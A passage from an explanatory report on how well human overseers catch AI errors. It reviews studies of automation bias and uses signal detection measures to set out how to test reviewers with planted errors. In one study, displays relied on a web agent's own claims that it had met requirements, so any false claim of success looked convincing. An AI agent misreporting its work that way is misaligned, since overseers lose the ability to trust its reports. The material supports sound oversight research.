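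The table shows the share of correct decisions. (The pharmacists judged different photographs when working alone, so the "No AI" figures are averages for all wrong or all right drugs.)

| What the AI system did | Cases per 100 | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong drug | 22 | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Approved a wrong drug | 2 | 81% | 77% | 83% |
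| Approved the right drug | 60 | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| Rejected the right drug | 16 | 95% | 81% | 86% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected against the most dangerous error, in which the system approves a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83% and 77% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. It is also unclear how the histogram could have helped. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the histogram showed high certainty both when the system approved a wrong drug and when it approved the right one.

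We can estimate the effect on oversight by counting every disagreement with the system as a flag. With the histogram, pharmacists flagged about 86% of the system's errors and 5% of its correct recommendations. Without it, they flagged 81% and 3%. Their d′ was about the same (2.7 with the histogram and 2.8 without), but c was lower with the histogram (0.3 with and 0.5 without). So the histogram seems mainly to have made pharmacists disagree more readily, which fits Lester and colleagues' suggestion that it introduced doubt.

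The histogram may have had a benefit that this average doesn't show. When the system recommended rejecting a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram did better whether the drug was wrong or right, so the histogram may have given them useful information. But with 15 people in each group, it's hard to tell.

The histogram group also made faster decisions in all four situations and trusted the system more by the end, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower (93.1% versus 94.2%). Its members were about seven years younger on average, which could account for some of the speed. Eye tracking in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that pharmacists looked at the original photographs for longer when the system displayed its uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the faster decisions.

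Showing an AI system's confidence can also lead an overseer to collect less evidence. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when the system's prediction was confident. That is a sensible way to save time if confident predictions are nearly always right. But if the system makes 50 errors and is highly confident about 20 of them, an overseer who never opens the high-confidence cases can catch at most 30.

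### Risk scores and red ink

Some systems give the overseer a number meant to raise suspicion. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to grade the same course paper along with a made-up report from an AI-text detector. The report put the AI-written share at either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers, it also highlighted four formulaic sentences in red and included an invitation to review them.

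| Reported AI share | Highlighting | Average mark (0–100) | Logical structure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | 73 | 4.5 |
| 7% | Red | 72 | 4.4 |
| 87% | None | 61 | 3.5 |
| 87% | Red | 52 | 2.9 |

A teacher who trusts the detector has some reason to think that the 87% paper was written by AI. But that doesn't affect whether its argument is logical, and every teacher read the same argument. The highlighted sentences contained no obvious factual or logical mistakes. Highlighting them made little difference to the mark when the reported share was low but lowered it by nine points when the share was high, perhaps because teachers who were already suspicious took the highlighting as proof.

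The experiment shows that a risk score can affect unrelated judgments. The experiment can't show how well teachers detect a false accusation, because they saw only one paper and there was no true answer about who wrote it. The contrast between 7% and 87% was also deliberately extreme, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a detector before.

People don't always defer to an AI's accusations, either. In the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the AI system's accuracy and its confidence in each judgment. This information seemed to discourage them from blindly following its accusations, but they also rejected confident accusations that were correct. A score that flags someone as lying can therefore lead to misses in one setting and false alarms in another, and a company needs to count both to know which to expect.

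### Summaries of an agent's work

Someone checking an AI agent's work may have to read a record of dozens of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to present such records. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent.

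In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists every step along with screenshots and summaries. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Many participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

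The second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that cited screenshots as evidence, and a "specification" that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
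| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but it also took the longest, and each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to easier tasks. Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website and then compared prices, but one of those prices can still be wrong.

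In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Participants could click on a requirement to see the relevant step and screenshot, and a green check mark showed that the agent considered the requirement met. Each participant judged four answers with this design and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
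| All judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after finding an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful effect on accuracy. People in this small sample found errors faster with the new design, but counts calculated from the reported averages show that participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each design. The four-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from two false alarms with the old design and none with the new one.

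The green check marks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a check mark. Such a display makes the agent's claim more convincing without adding evidence. A note that the agent had looked for the child's price but not found it would have been more useful, and participants in the second study asked for more help with information that the agent hadn't found.

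The new design may do better or worse in ordinary use. Participants could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Why approval and confidence are poor guides

Other studies have found the same gap between how people feel about a display and how well they do with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence, but their accuracy was 49.8% before they saw it and 48.8% after. They could have reached about 76% by always accepting the system's answer.

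People can also misjudge how quickly they work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep diagnostics, users thought explanations made checking faster, but the work took about twice as long on average with them. Some of the extra time may have been useful, since one participant said the explanations made them look again more closely.

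Explanations don't always make people more confident. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants welcomed explanations and spent more time looking at them, but neither their confidence nor their acceptance of the advice changed significantly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were equally confident whether they saw either of two kinds of explanation or none. They were more confident when the system displayed high certainty. These results make a particular explanation's effect harder to predict, but they aren't evidence that people who react favorably to an explanation are better at detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs.

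In the agent study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Each successful check gave them a reason to feel thorough. A design that makes the easy checks easier could therefore increase people's confidence without helping them find the error.

This matters if a company uses confidence to decide which judgments to review. For example, the delivery company might have a colleague check the decisions its managers are least sure about. If the managers respond like the people who used the new agent display, they will be less sure about the errors they caught (4.2 out of 7) than about the ones they missed (4.8). The colleague would then spend more time confirming errors the managers had already caught than finding the ones they missed.

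## What the overseer brings

Two managers with the same screen and workload can catch different numbers of errors. One may know more about dispatching, have seen the software fail before, or worry less about annoying her boss. Some of these differences affect her sensitivity, and others affect only her threshold.

### Knowing the job and knowing the system

A former dispatcher knows the job, so she can judge from a résumé roughly what score an applicant deserves. Someone who has worked with the software for a year may know that it misreads dates that put the day before the month. She will check those résumés, but she may not know what their scores should have been.

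A lack of subject knowledge can cause both misses and false alarms, which means low sensitivity. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to people who didn't understand a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

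Experience seems to improve sensitivity too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
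|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the less experienced ones on mammograms where the suggestion was right. If they had simply been more inclined to reject suggestions, they would have done worse on those mammograms. But they still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

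In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback from an AI system improved students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as the improvement among all participants (13.4). Incorrect feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point drop among all participants. Both results fit the word-puzzle experiment, in which knowledge raised sensitivity but did not change the threshold.

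Knowing how the system fails also helps. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) uses two measures to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right outputs that fit it. In the earlier interview example, 30 of the 50 wrong scores came from the 100 poor recordings, so the pattern "poor recording" has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 30/70, or about 0.43.

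Suppose the manager has a d′ of 1.5 and at first uses the same threshold for every recording. She catches 25 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags about 63 of the 950 correct scores. Once she knows the pattern, she objects more readily to scores from poor recordings and catches 84% of the errors there. She objects less readily to the rest and catches 31%. In total she now catches 31 errors and wrongly flags 42 scores. Her d′ over all the scores rises to about 2.0 because she moved her threshold in the right direction for each group, although she is no better at judging any single recording.

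This works only for errors that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5 in older language models' answers to school math problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would get no help with the other 89% of its errors.

Someone who knows when to doubt a model may still not know the right answer. Stringham and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's failure patterns. It did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model. One possible reason is that people recognized a question the model would get wrong but couldn't answer it themselves.

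### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer.

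| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These figures are shares of all trials, so the public followed about 18% of the wrong recommendations and the cadets about 8%. If the cadets rejected correct advice no more often than the public did, they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

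The second row probably doesn't measure how often people rejected correct advice. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials is about 90% of those with correct advice, and it is very unlikely that people rejected it that often. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it, so the figure seems to include everyone who was right from the start and had no reason to switch. The experiment therefore shows that cadets followed incorrect advice less often, but not whether they also rejected correct advice more often.

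It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice trials right, against 52% for the public, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but the gap remained after they adjusted for practice results, trust in AI and AI background, and none of these predicted who followed wrong advice. Training in decision-making could still explain the gap, but so could the academy's selection of students, or the cadets taking a military task more seriously.

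The cadets paid more attention than the public to what the instructions said about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Relying more on a well-tested system is usually sensible, but it couldn't help in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often.

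### Whether warnings work

The simplest way to influence an overseer is to tell her that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. A patient had the disease only if most of the cells were a particular color.

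After some practice with feedback, participants classified 60 samples with recommendations from an AI system. The system was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 mixture of colors. After hearing that the AI was off, participants classified 25 more samples.

The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The second experiment had 198 people recruited online, half of whom received a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that received the warning but no AI recommendations.

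The table shows how often people misclassified samples the AI got wrong, both with the AI and afterwards. The middle column shows the same rates for equally mixed samples with the opposite majority, which the AI got right.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Errors of the first kind after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
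| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: Warning, never any AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

People kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it. In the third experiment, those who had worked with the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical samples on their own, four times the rate of people who had never used it. Those who had been warned misclassified 15%, which did not differ significantly from either group. The second experiment gives clearer evidence that warnings reduce the problem.

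While the AI was on, the general warning roughly halved the errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, although the procedure was nearly the same. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

In the first experiment, the group without a figure accepted wrong answers from the AI even though they knew roughly how often it failed. They estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17% and closer than either informed group's estimate. Ignorance of the AI's errors therefore can't explain why people followed it.

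A general warning could raise hits and false alarms together, like the banner on the hiring manager's screen. We can check this roughly with the second experiment. Unwarned participants rejected 70% of the wrong recommendations (hits) and 6% of the right ones (false alarms) on equally mixed samples, a d′ of about 2.1. If the warning had raised hits to 83% only by lowering their threshold for rejection, false alarms should have risen to about 13%, but they stayed at 6%.

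So the warning probably did more than make people contrary. It may have got them to look at the sample before they agreed. But the task was very easy, and participants who were suspicious could usually resolve their doubts with one look. A hiring manager who suspects a score may read the whole résumé and still be unsure, and then a warning could well produce false alarms. The participants also didn't have to be clinicians, and nobody's health depended on their answers.

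Vicente and Matute also cite earlier studies with less encouraging results. In one, people followed wrong advice even though they knew the AI could be wrong. In another, a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Some people are suspicious without a warning. In the annotation experiment, participants with a less favorable view of AI missed fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, so they seem to have had a lower threshold for rejecting a figure. They were more accurate overall when four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, the same suspicion could easily have made them less accurate.

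### Practice with feedback

Telling someone that a system fails may have less effect than letting her see it fail. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites an earlier study in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. His own theory describes how people combine the two kinds of information:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs that proved right) / (κ + outputs seen)

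κ is how many outputs the statement counts for in the person's estimate. Suppose the manager hears that the software is right 80% of the time, and this counts as much to her as seeing 20 scores. If she then sees 60 scores that are all correct, her estimate rises to (16 + 60) / 80, or 95%. A warning therefore wears off unless she sees errors that confirm it. Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, and the annotation experiment gives some reason to doubt it. People judged the next seven figures the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. But nobody told them which figures were wrong, so many may not have noticed.

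Feedback reduces that problem. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people judged which of two texts an AI system had written. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they had picked a bad rule and couldn't discover that it was bad. In terms of the lens model, feedback taught people which cues to trust.

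Such gains can last. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) retested 342 people five months after they were trained to spot AI-generated faces. None of the 20 comparisons with scores from right after training showed a significant decline. The largest drop was 7.3 percentage points and the largest gain was 6.4. But spotting an AI-generated face is different from noticing that an AI system misread a résumé. Fake faces may share visual flaws, while errors in résumé scores can have many unrelated causes.

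The experiments that train people on a system's actual errors are smaller and less conclusive. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would rely on a language model's answer to each of 20 questions, then taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the questions. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average gain was large. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied a description that didn't fit. The study had no untrained comparison group and no later test, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teaching or how long it lasted.

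*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tested people immediately and again after a delay. Those who learned a robot's behavior partly from erroneous examples improved slightly between the two tests, while the control group got slightly worse. The differences did not support the researchers' hypotheses, so this is only weak evidence.

The closest evidence on catching errors comes from programmers who checked AI-generated code. They improved after seeing their results, but only within a single session.

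People with general training about AI can still be misled by its errors. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk abstract, reports that physicians with AI training were 14 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis. The abstract compares them with unassisted physicians, but the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares them with physicians who received error-free AI advice. If the preprint is right, some of the 14 points would reflect the lack of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The trial studied only trained physicians, so it can't show how much the training helped.

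Ordinary work with an AI system may not be good practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true, first with an AI system's help and then without it. Their unaided accuracy declined over four weeks. Trattner points out that the study had no comparison group, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

Training can also move the manager's threshold for objecting. If half of the practice cases contain errors, she may come to expect errors and object too often when only 5% of real scores are wrong. If only 5% of the practice cases contain errors, she will need hundreds of cases to see more than a few, and research on rare targets suggests that constant feedback will make her more reluctant to object.

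### What it costs to object

An overseer may know how much worse the company considers a miss than a false alarm and still base her decisions on how much each mistake would hurt her personally.

Consider again an overseer with Ines's sensitivity, 5% errors, and a company that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Her best threshold catches 40 of 50 errors and wrongly flags 190 sound outputs. Now suppose she has to write a report on every flag, and each report bothers her as much as five false alarms would. She has to write it even when she is right, so the stakes for an error fall from 19 to 14, and the stakes for a sound output rise from 1 to 6. The formula for the best threshold then gives:

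β* = 19 × 6/14 ≈ 8.1, so c* = ln 8.1 / 1.68 ≈ 1.25

At this threshold she catches only 17 errors and wrongly flags about as many sound outputs. She can tell the two apart as well as before, and she still cares about errors, but because of the paperwork she catches 23 fewer of them.

Beck and colleagues found a much weaker version of this effect. The effort of entering the right figure made people accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This fits a higher threshold for rejecting figures better than it fits carelessness, which should have made people less accurate.

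In the same experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it. Participants may also have been trying hard already, and money can't help someone who doesn't understand the reporting rules.

Production targets could do more damage, because they leave the manager less time to check outputs and each objection puts her further behind. There is little direct evidence for this. The trial record in Veeva's *mitigating automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges* lists financial incentives for efficiency as a reason physicians may accept AI recommendations uncritically. This is an assumption behind the trial, which tests a nudge rather than a change in pay.

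The effect of accountability depends on what the overseer has to answer for. She has a reason to object more if her employer blames her for errors she passed, and to object less if it blames her for overriding a score that turns out to have been right. If she has to explain how she reached each decision, whatever the outcome, she has a reason to look at the evidence, which could improve her sensitivity.

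Overseers may fear blame for a wrong override more than blame for letting a bad score pass. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and letting a score pass looks like inaction. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues that clinicians who worry about defending their decisions may defer more to an AI system, though it acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow AI advice against their own judgment to avoid being responsible for an error. If they are right, a company that makes its managers personally liable for hiring decisions could find that they miss more of the AI's errors, unless it also promises not to punish a well-reasoned override that turns out to be wrong.

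## How to test whether overseers catch errors

Ordinary work records show which scores a manager flagged, but not how many errors she missed, because an error she passed looks just like a sound score. To count the missed errors, a company has to give her outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose the delivery company does this because it is thinking of buying a new review screen.

### Deciding what counts as an error

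The company has to write down what counts as an error before it builds the test. It might call a score inaccurate if it differs by more than five points from the score the software gives after someone corrects its reading of the résumé. Without a limit, a manager who sensibly ignored a one-point difference would be recorded as missing an error. If the company set the limit after seeing which scores managers flagged, it could reclassify awkward cases until the result looked good.

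The managers have to know the standard too. In their pay-decision studies, Jakob and colleagues taught participants the rule for deserving a raise, checked three times that they had understood the instructions, and removed anyone who failed the same check twice. The researchers also excluded people with a d′ below 0.1, suspecting that they hadn't engaged with the task. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people judge discrimination, but a company should keep such results because it most needs to find the managers who can't tell errors from sound scores.

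### Building a set of known errors

Suppose the test has 200 scores, of which 40 are errors and 160 are sound. Real errors would be best, but they are hard to collect. The company's files contain only the errors that somebody caught, which are probably easier to spot than the rest. The company could instead check randomly chosen scores thoroughly, for example by phoning former employers, but if 1% of scores are wrong, it would have to check about 4,000 to find 40 errors. It will therefore probably have to plant most of the errors in the test.

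Peh and colleagues ran into a practical problem when they designed a test of how well people check AI-written drafts. They told the AI model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, and it refused all five times. Sometimes it also explained why, which would have given the planted error away. They now let the model write its draft and have a program insert the errors afterwards. These errors copy types that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims that the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content. (Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and they have tried the grading only on simulated candidates.)

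Planted errors can easily be too obvious. If the company changed a score from 78 to 48 but left "experience: 11 years" on the screen, a manager could spot the mismatch without opening the résumé. The company should instead change the extracted experience to one year and let the software recalculate the score. Everything on the screen would then be consistent, as it is when the software really misreads a date. The company should also include the few real errors it has. If managers catch 80% of the planted errors and only 40% of the real ones, the planted ones are probably too easy.

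The company should choose the correct scores as carefully as the wrong ones. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that someone who objects to everything unusual raises false alarms. For the same reason, the company should include applicants with unusual careers whose scores are correct.

Visible features of a case shouldn't reveal whether the output is wrong. In the first pay study, all the unjust denials involved women and all the undeserved raises went to men, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of an employee's gender on sensitivity from the effect of the panel's decision. A later study used all four combinations. If every misread date in the company's test came from a foreign résumé and every sound score from a domestic one, managers could do well just by distrusting foreign applicants.

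The company also has to decide whether managers may use a chatbot during the test. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft with errors and the source it was based on, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. A manager who pasted in the résumé and the extracted facts might therefore do very well because the chatbot caught the errors. That is fine if she will have the same chatbot at work, but the result then measures how well she does with the chatbot's help.

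### Hiding the errors in ordinary work

People may read more carefully when they know that someone is testing them. The company can reduce this problem by mixing the test cases into the managers' normal queue. It can tell managers that it sometimes inserts test cases, as long as it doesn't say which ones. The company should either use invented applicants or restore the correct scores before any letters go out, so that no real person loses an interview because a manager missed a planted error.

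The company will need new cases for each round, because managers who share an office may tell each other about the dispatcher with the strange dates. Peh and colleagues point out that once a question circulates among candidates, it no longer measures what it did.

Someone also has to verify the scores presumed sound, because ordinary scores may contain errors. Suppose the company takes its 160 "sound" scores straight from the queue, and 8 of them are really errors. If a manager catches 5 of these, the company wrongly records 5 hits as false alarms. With 24 hits on the planted errors and 16 recorded false alarms in total, her d′ would appear to be about 1.5 when it was really about 1.7.

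For each score, the company should record whether the manager flagged it, how long she took and what she thought was wrong. Her explanation shows whether she found the misread date or objected to something else. If two managers normally review each score, the company should test them as a pair. Gaube and colleagues saw a risk in their hiring example that it would become unclear which of two overseers was responsible, and testing each person alone wouldn't reveal this.

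### Comparing two screens

To compare the old screen with the new one, the company should change nothing else. If managers also get training on the day the new screen arrives, nobody will know which of the two helped. Each manager can use both screens, with half the managers starting on the new one. The company needs two sets of 200 scores, and it should show each set on the old screen to some managers and on the new screen to others, so that an easier set doesn't make one screen look better.

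Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 40 errors | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |
| False alarms, of 160 sound scores | 16 (10%) | 48 (30%) |
| Corrected hit rate | 24.5 / 41 = 59.8% | 32.5 / 41 = 79.3% |
| Corrected false alarm rate | 16.5 / 161 = 10.2% | 48.5 / 161 = 30.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | −0.15 |

Each corrected rate is the count plus 0.5, divided by the total plus 1. The usual formulas then convert these rates into d′ and c.

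With the new screen, managers caught 80% of errors instead of 60% because they objected more often. Their c fell a lot and their d′ fell slightly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the higher catch rate even though managers had become slightly worse at telling wrong scores from sound ones. With the old screen's d′ of 1.51, they would have caught about 84% of errors if they had flagged 30% of the sound scores. The company could therefore try asking its managers to object more readily before it pays for new software.

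The new screen caught 8 more errors but raised 32 more false alarms, or four for each extra error caught. It is an improvement only if missing an error is more than four times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound score.

### Perfect scores and small numbers

Without the correction, d′ can't be calculated when a rate is 0% or 100%. If a manager catches all 10 errors in a short test, her hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. With the correction, the rate becomes 10.5 / 11, or 95%, and d′ is finite. Peh and colleagues recommend this method because a checking task usually contains few errors, so perfect rates are common.

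The correction makes the result depend on the length of the test. A manager who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.4 on a test with 5 errors and 20 sound scores, and about 5.0 on one with 40 errors and 160 sound scores. The company should compare corrected values only between tests of the same length and apply the correction to every manager, including those who make mistakes.

A perfect result on a few errors is also weak evidence. Someone who catches 5 out of 5 could have a true hit rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at least 90%, she would have to catch 29 out of 29. Peh and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how often a model must fail a question before concluding that it can't answer the question alone.

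For imperfect results, the approximate standard error of d′ is:

SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_E φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n_S φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n_E is the number of errors, n_S is the number of sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The standard error of d′ is about 0.24 for the old screen and 0.25 for the new one. The 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from a loss of about 0.9 to a gain of 0.5, and the interval for the change in c runs from −1.0 to −0.3. So the company can be fairly confident that the new screen made managers more willing to object, but it can't rule out that the screen also helped them tell errors from sound scores. It would need about 200 errors and 800 sound scores for each screen to narrow the interval for the change in d′ to 0.3 either way.

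Even large studies can give quite different estimates of the same effect. In the first study by Jakob and colleagues, the difference in threshold between denied and granted raises was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.73. When they repeated the study with new participants, the difference was 0.24, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A company that has tested a few managers once should repeat the test before it relies on the exact figure.

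### Differences between managers and between errors

The standard error above treats all the judgments as independent, but judgments by the same manager tend to resemble one another. Adding up several managers' counts can also give a misleading d′. Suppose two managers both have a d′ of 2. One objects readily and flags 98% of errors and 50% of sound scores. The other is reluctant and flags 50% of errors and 2% of sound scores. Together they flag 74% of errors and 26% of sound scores, which gives a d′ of only 1.3, so the company would underestimate how well each manager spots errors.

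A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating the average and the differences between people at the same time. One version is:

z(chance of a flag) = (d′ + aₚ)x − (c + bₚ) + wᵢ

The variable x is ½ for an error and −½ for a sound score. The terms aₚ and bₚ are how far manager p's sensitivity and threshold lie from their averages. The term wᵢ is how much more suspicious score i looks than other scores of its kind. If these three terms are zero, the equation reduces to the usual formulas. To compare the screens, the company adds one term for the change in d′ on the new screen and another for the change in c.

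Jakob and colleagues used a model that let participants differ overall and in how strongly each factor affected them. A term for individual scores matters when the company wants to generalize to errors outside the test. Without it, a result that depends on three unusually obvious errors may look more certain than it is.

Ranking managers takes more variety than comparing screens. Peh and colleagues cite research showing that how well someone does on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks she happens to get. If V is the variance in general skill between managers, V_T is the variance due to particular managers suiting particular tasks, and each manager does n tasks, then the share of the differences in their average results that reflects general skill is:

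V / (V + V_T / n)

This simplified version ignores other sources of error. If V_T is four times V, the share is 20% with one task and 80% with 16. A test made up of forty misread dates is closer to a test with one task than to a test with forty, so it would be a poor way to decide which manager is best at catching errors in general.

### What accuracy, agreement and override rates conceal

Companies often already have simpler figures, and it is tempting to use those instead.

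| | Old screen | New screen | Never objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% | 80% |
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Override rate | 20% | 40% | 0% |

With the new screen, managers caught more errors, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether overseers catch errors. It is even worse when errors are rare, because someone who never objects is then right nearly all the time.

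Neither the agreement rate nor the override rate shows whether people accepted the right scores and overrode the wrong ones. The override rate is particularly misleading here. With the old screen, managers missed 16 errors and overrode 16 sound scores, yet their override rate was 20%, exactly the share of scores that were wrong.

Measures of automation bias can mislead too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contracts and human oversight, cites a randomized study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That share would rise if the AI system helped them avoid other errors, even if they followed its wrong advice no more often. For example, 20 automation-bias errors are 25% of 80 errors but 50% of 40. A better measure of how often people accept wrong advice is the number of times they followed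 it divided by the number of times the advice was wrong.

### From the test to everyday work

A test in which 20% of scores are wrong doesn't show what threshold managers use when only 1% are, because people usually want more evidence when errors are rarer. Suppose a manager has a d′ of 1.51 and her c rises from 0.51 in the test to 1.51 at work. Her hit rate then falls from 60% to about 23%, though she is as good as before at telling errors from sound scores. (If the stakes stayed the same, the formula for the best threshold would justify a rise of about 2.1.)

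A company could use the concentrated test to measure d′ and a much longer test with rare errors to measure c. At one planted error per 100 scores, a test with 40 planted errors requires 4,000 scores, which would take ten managers four weeks if each reviews 100 scores a week. But if 1% of the real scores are already wrong, planting another 1% doubles the error rate that managers experience, so the company might have to plant fewer errors and run the test longer. The concentrated test may also overestimate d′, because managers have less reason to read each résumé closely when they rarely find errors.

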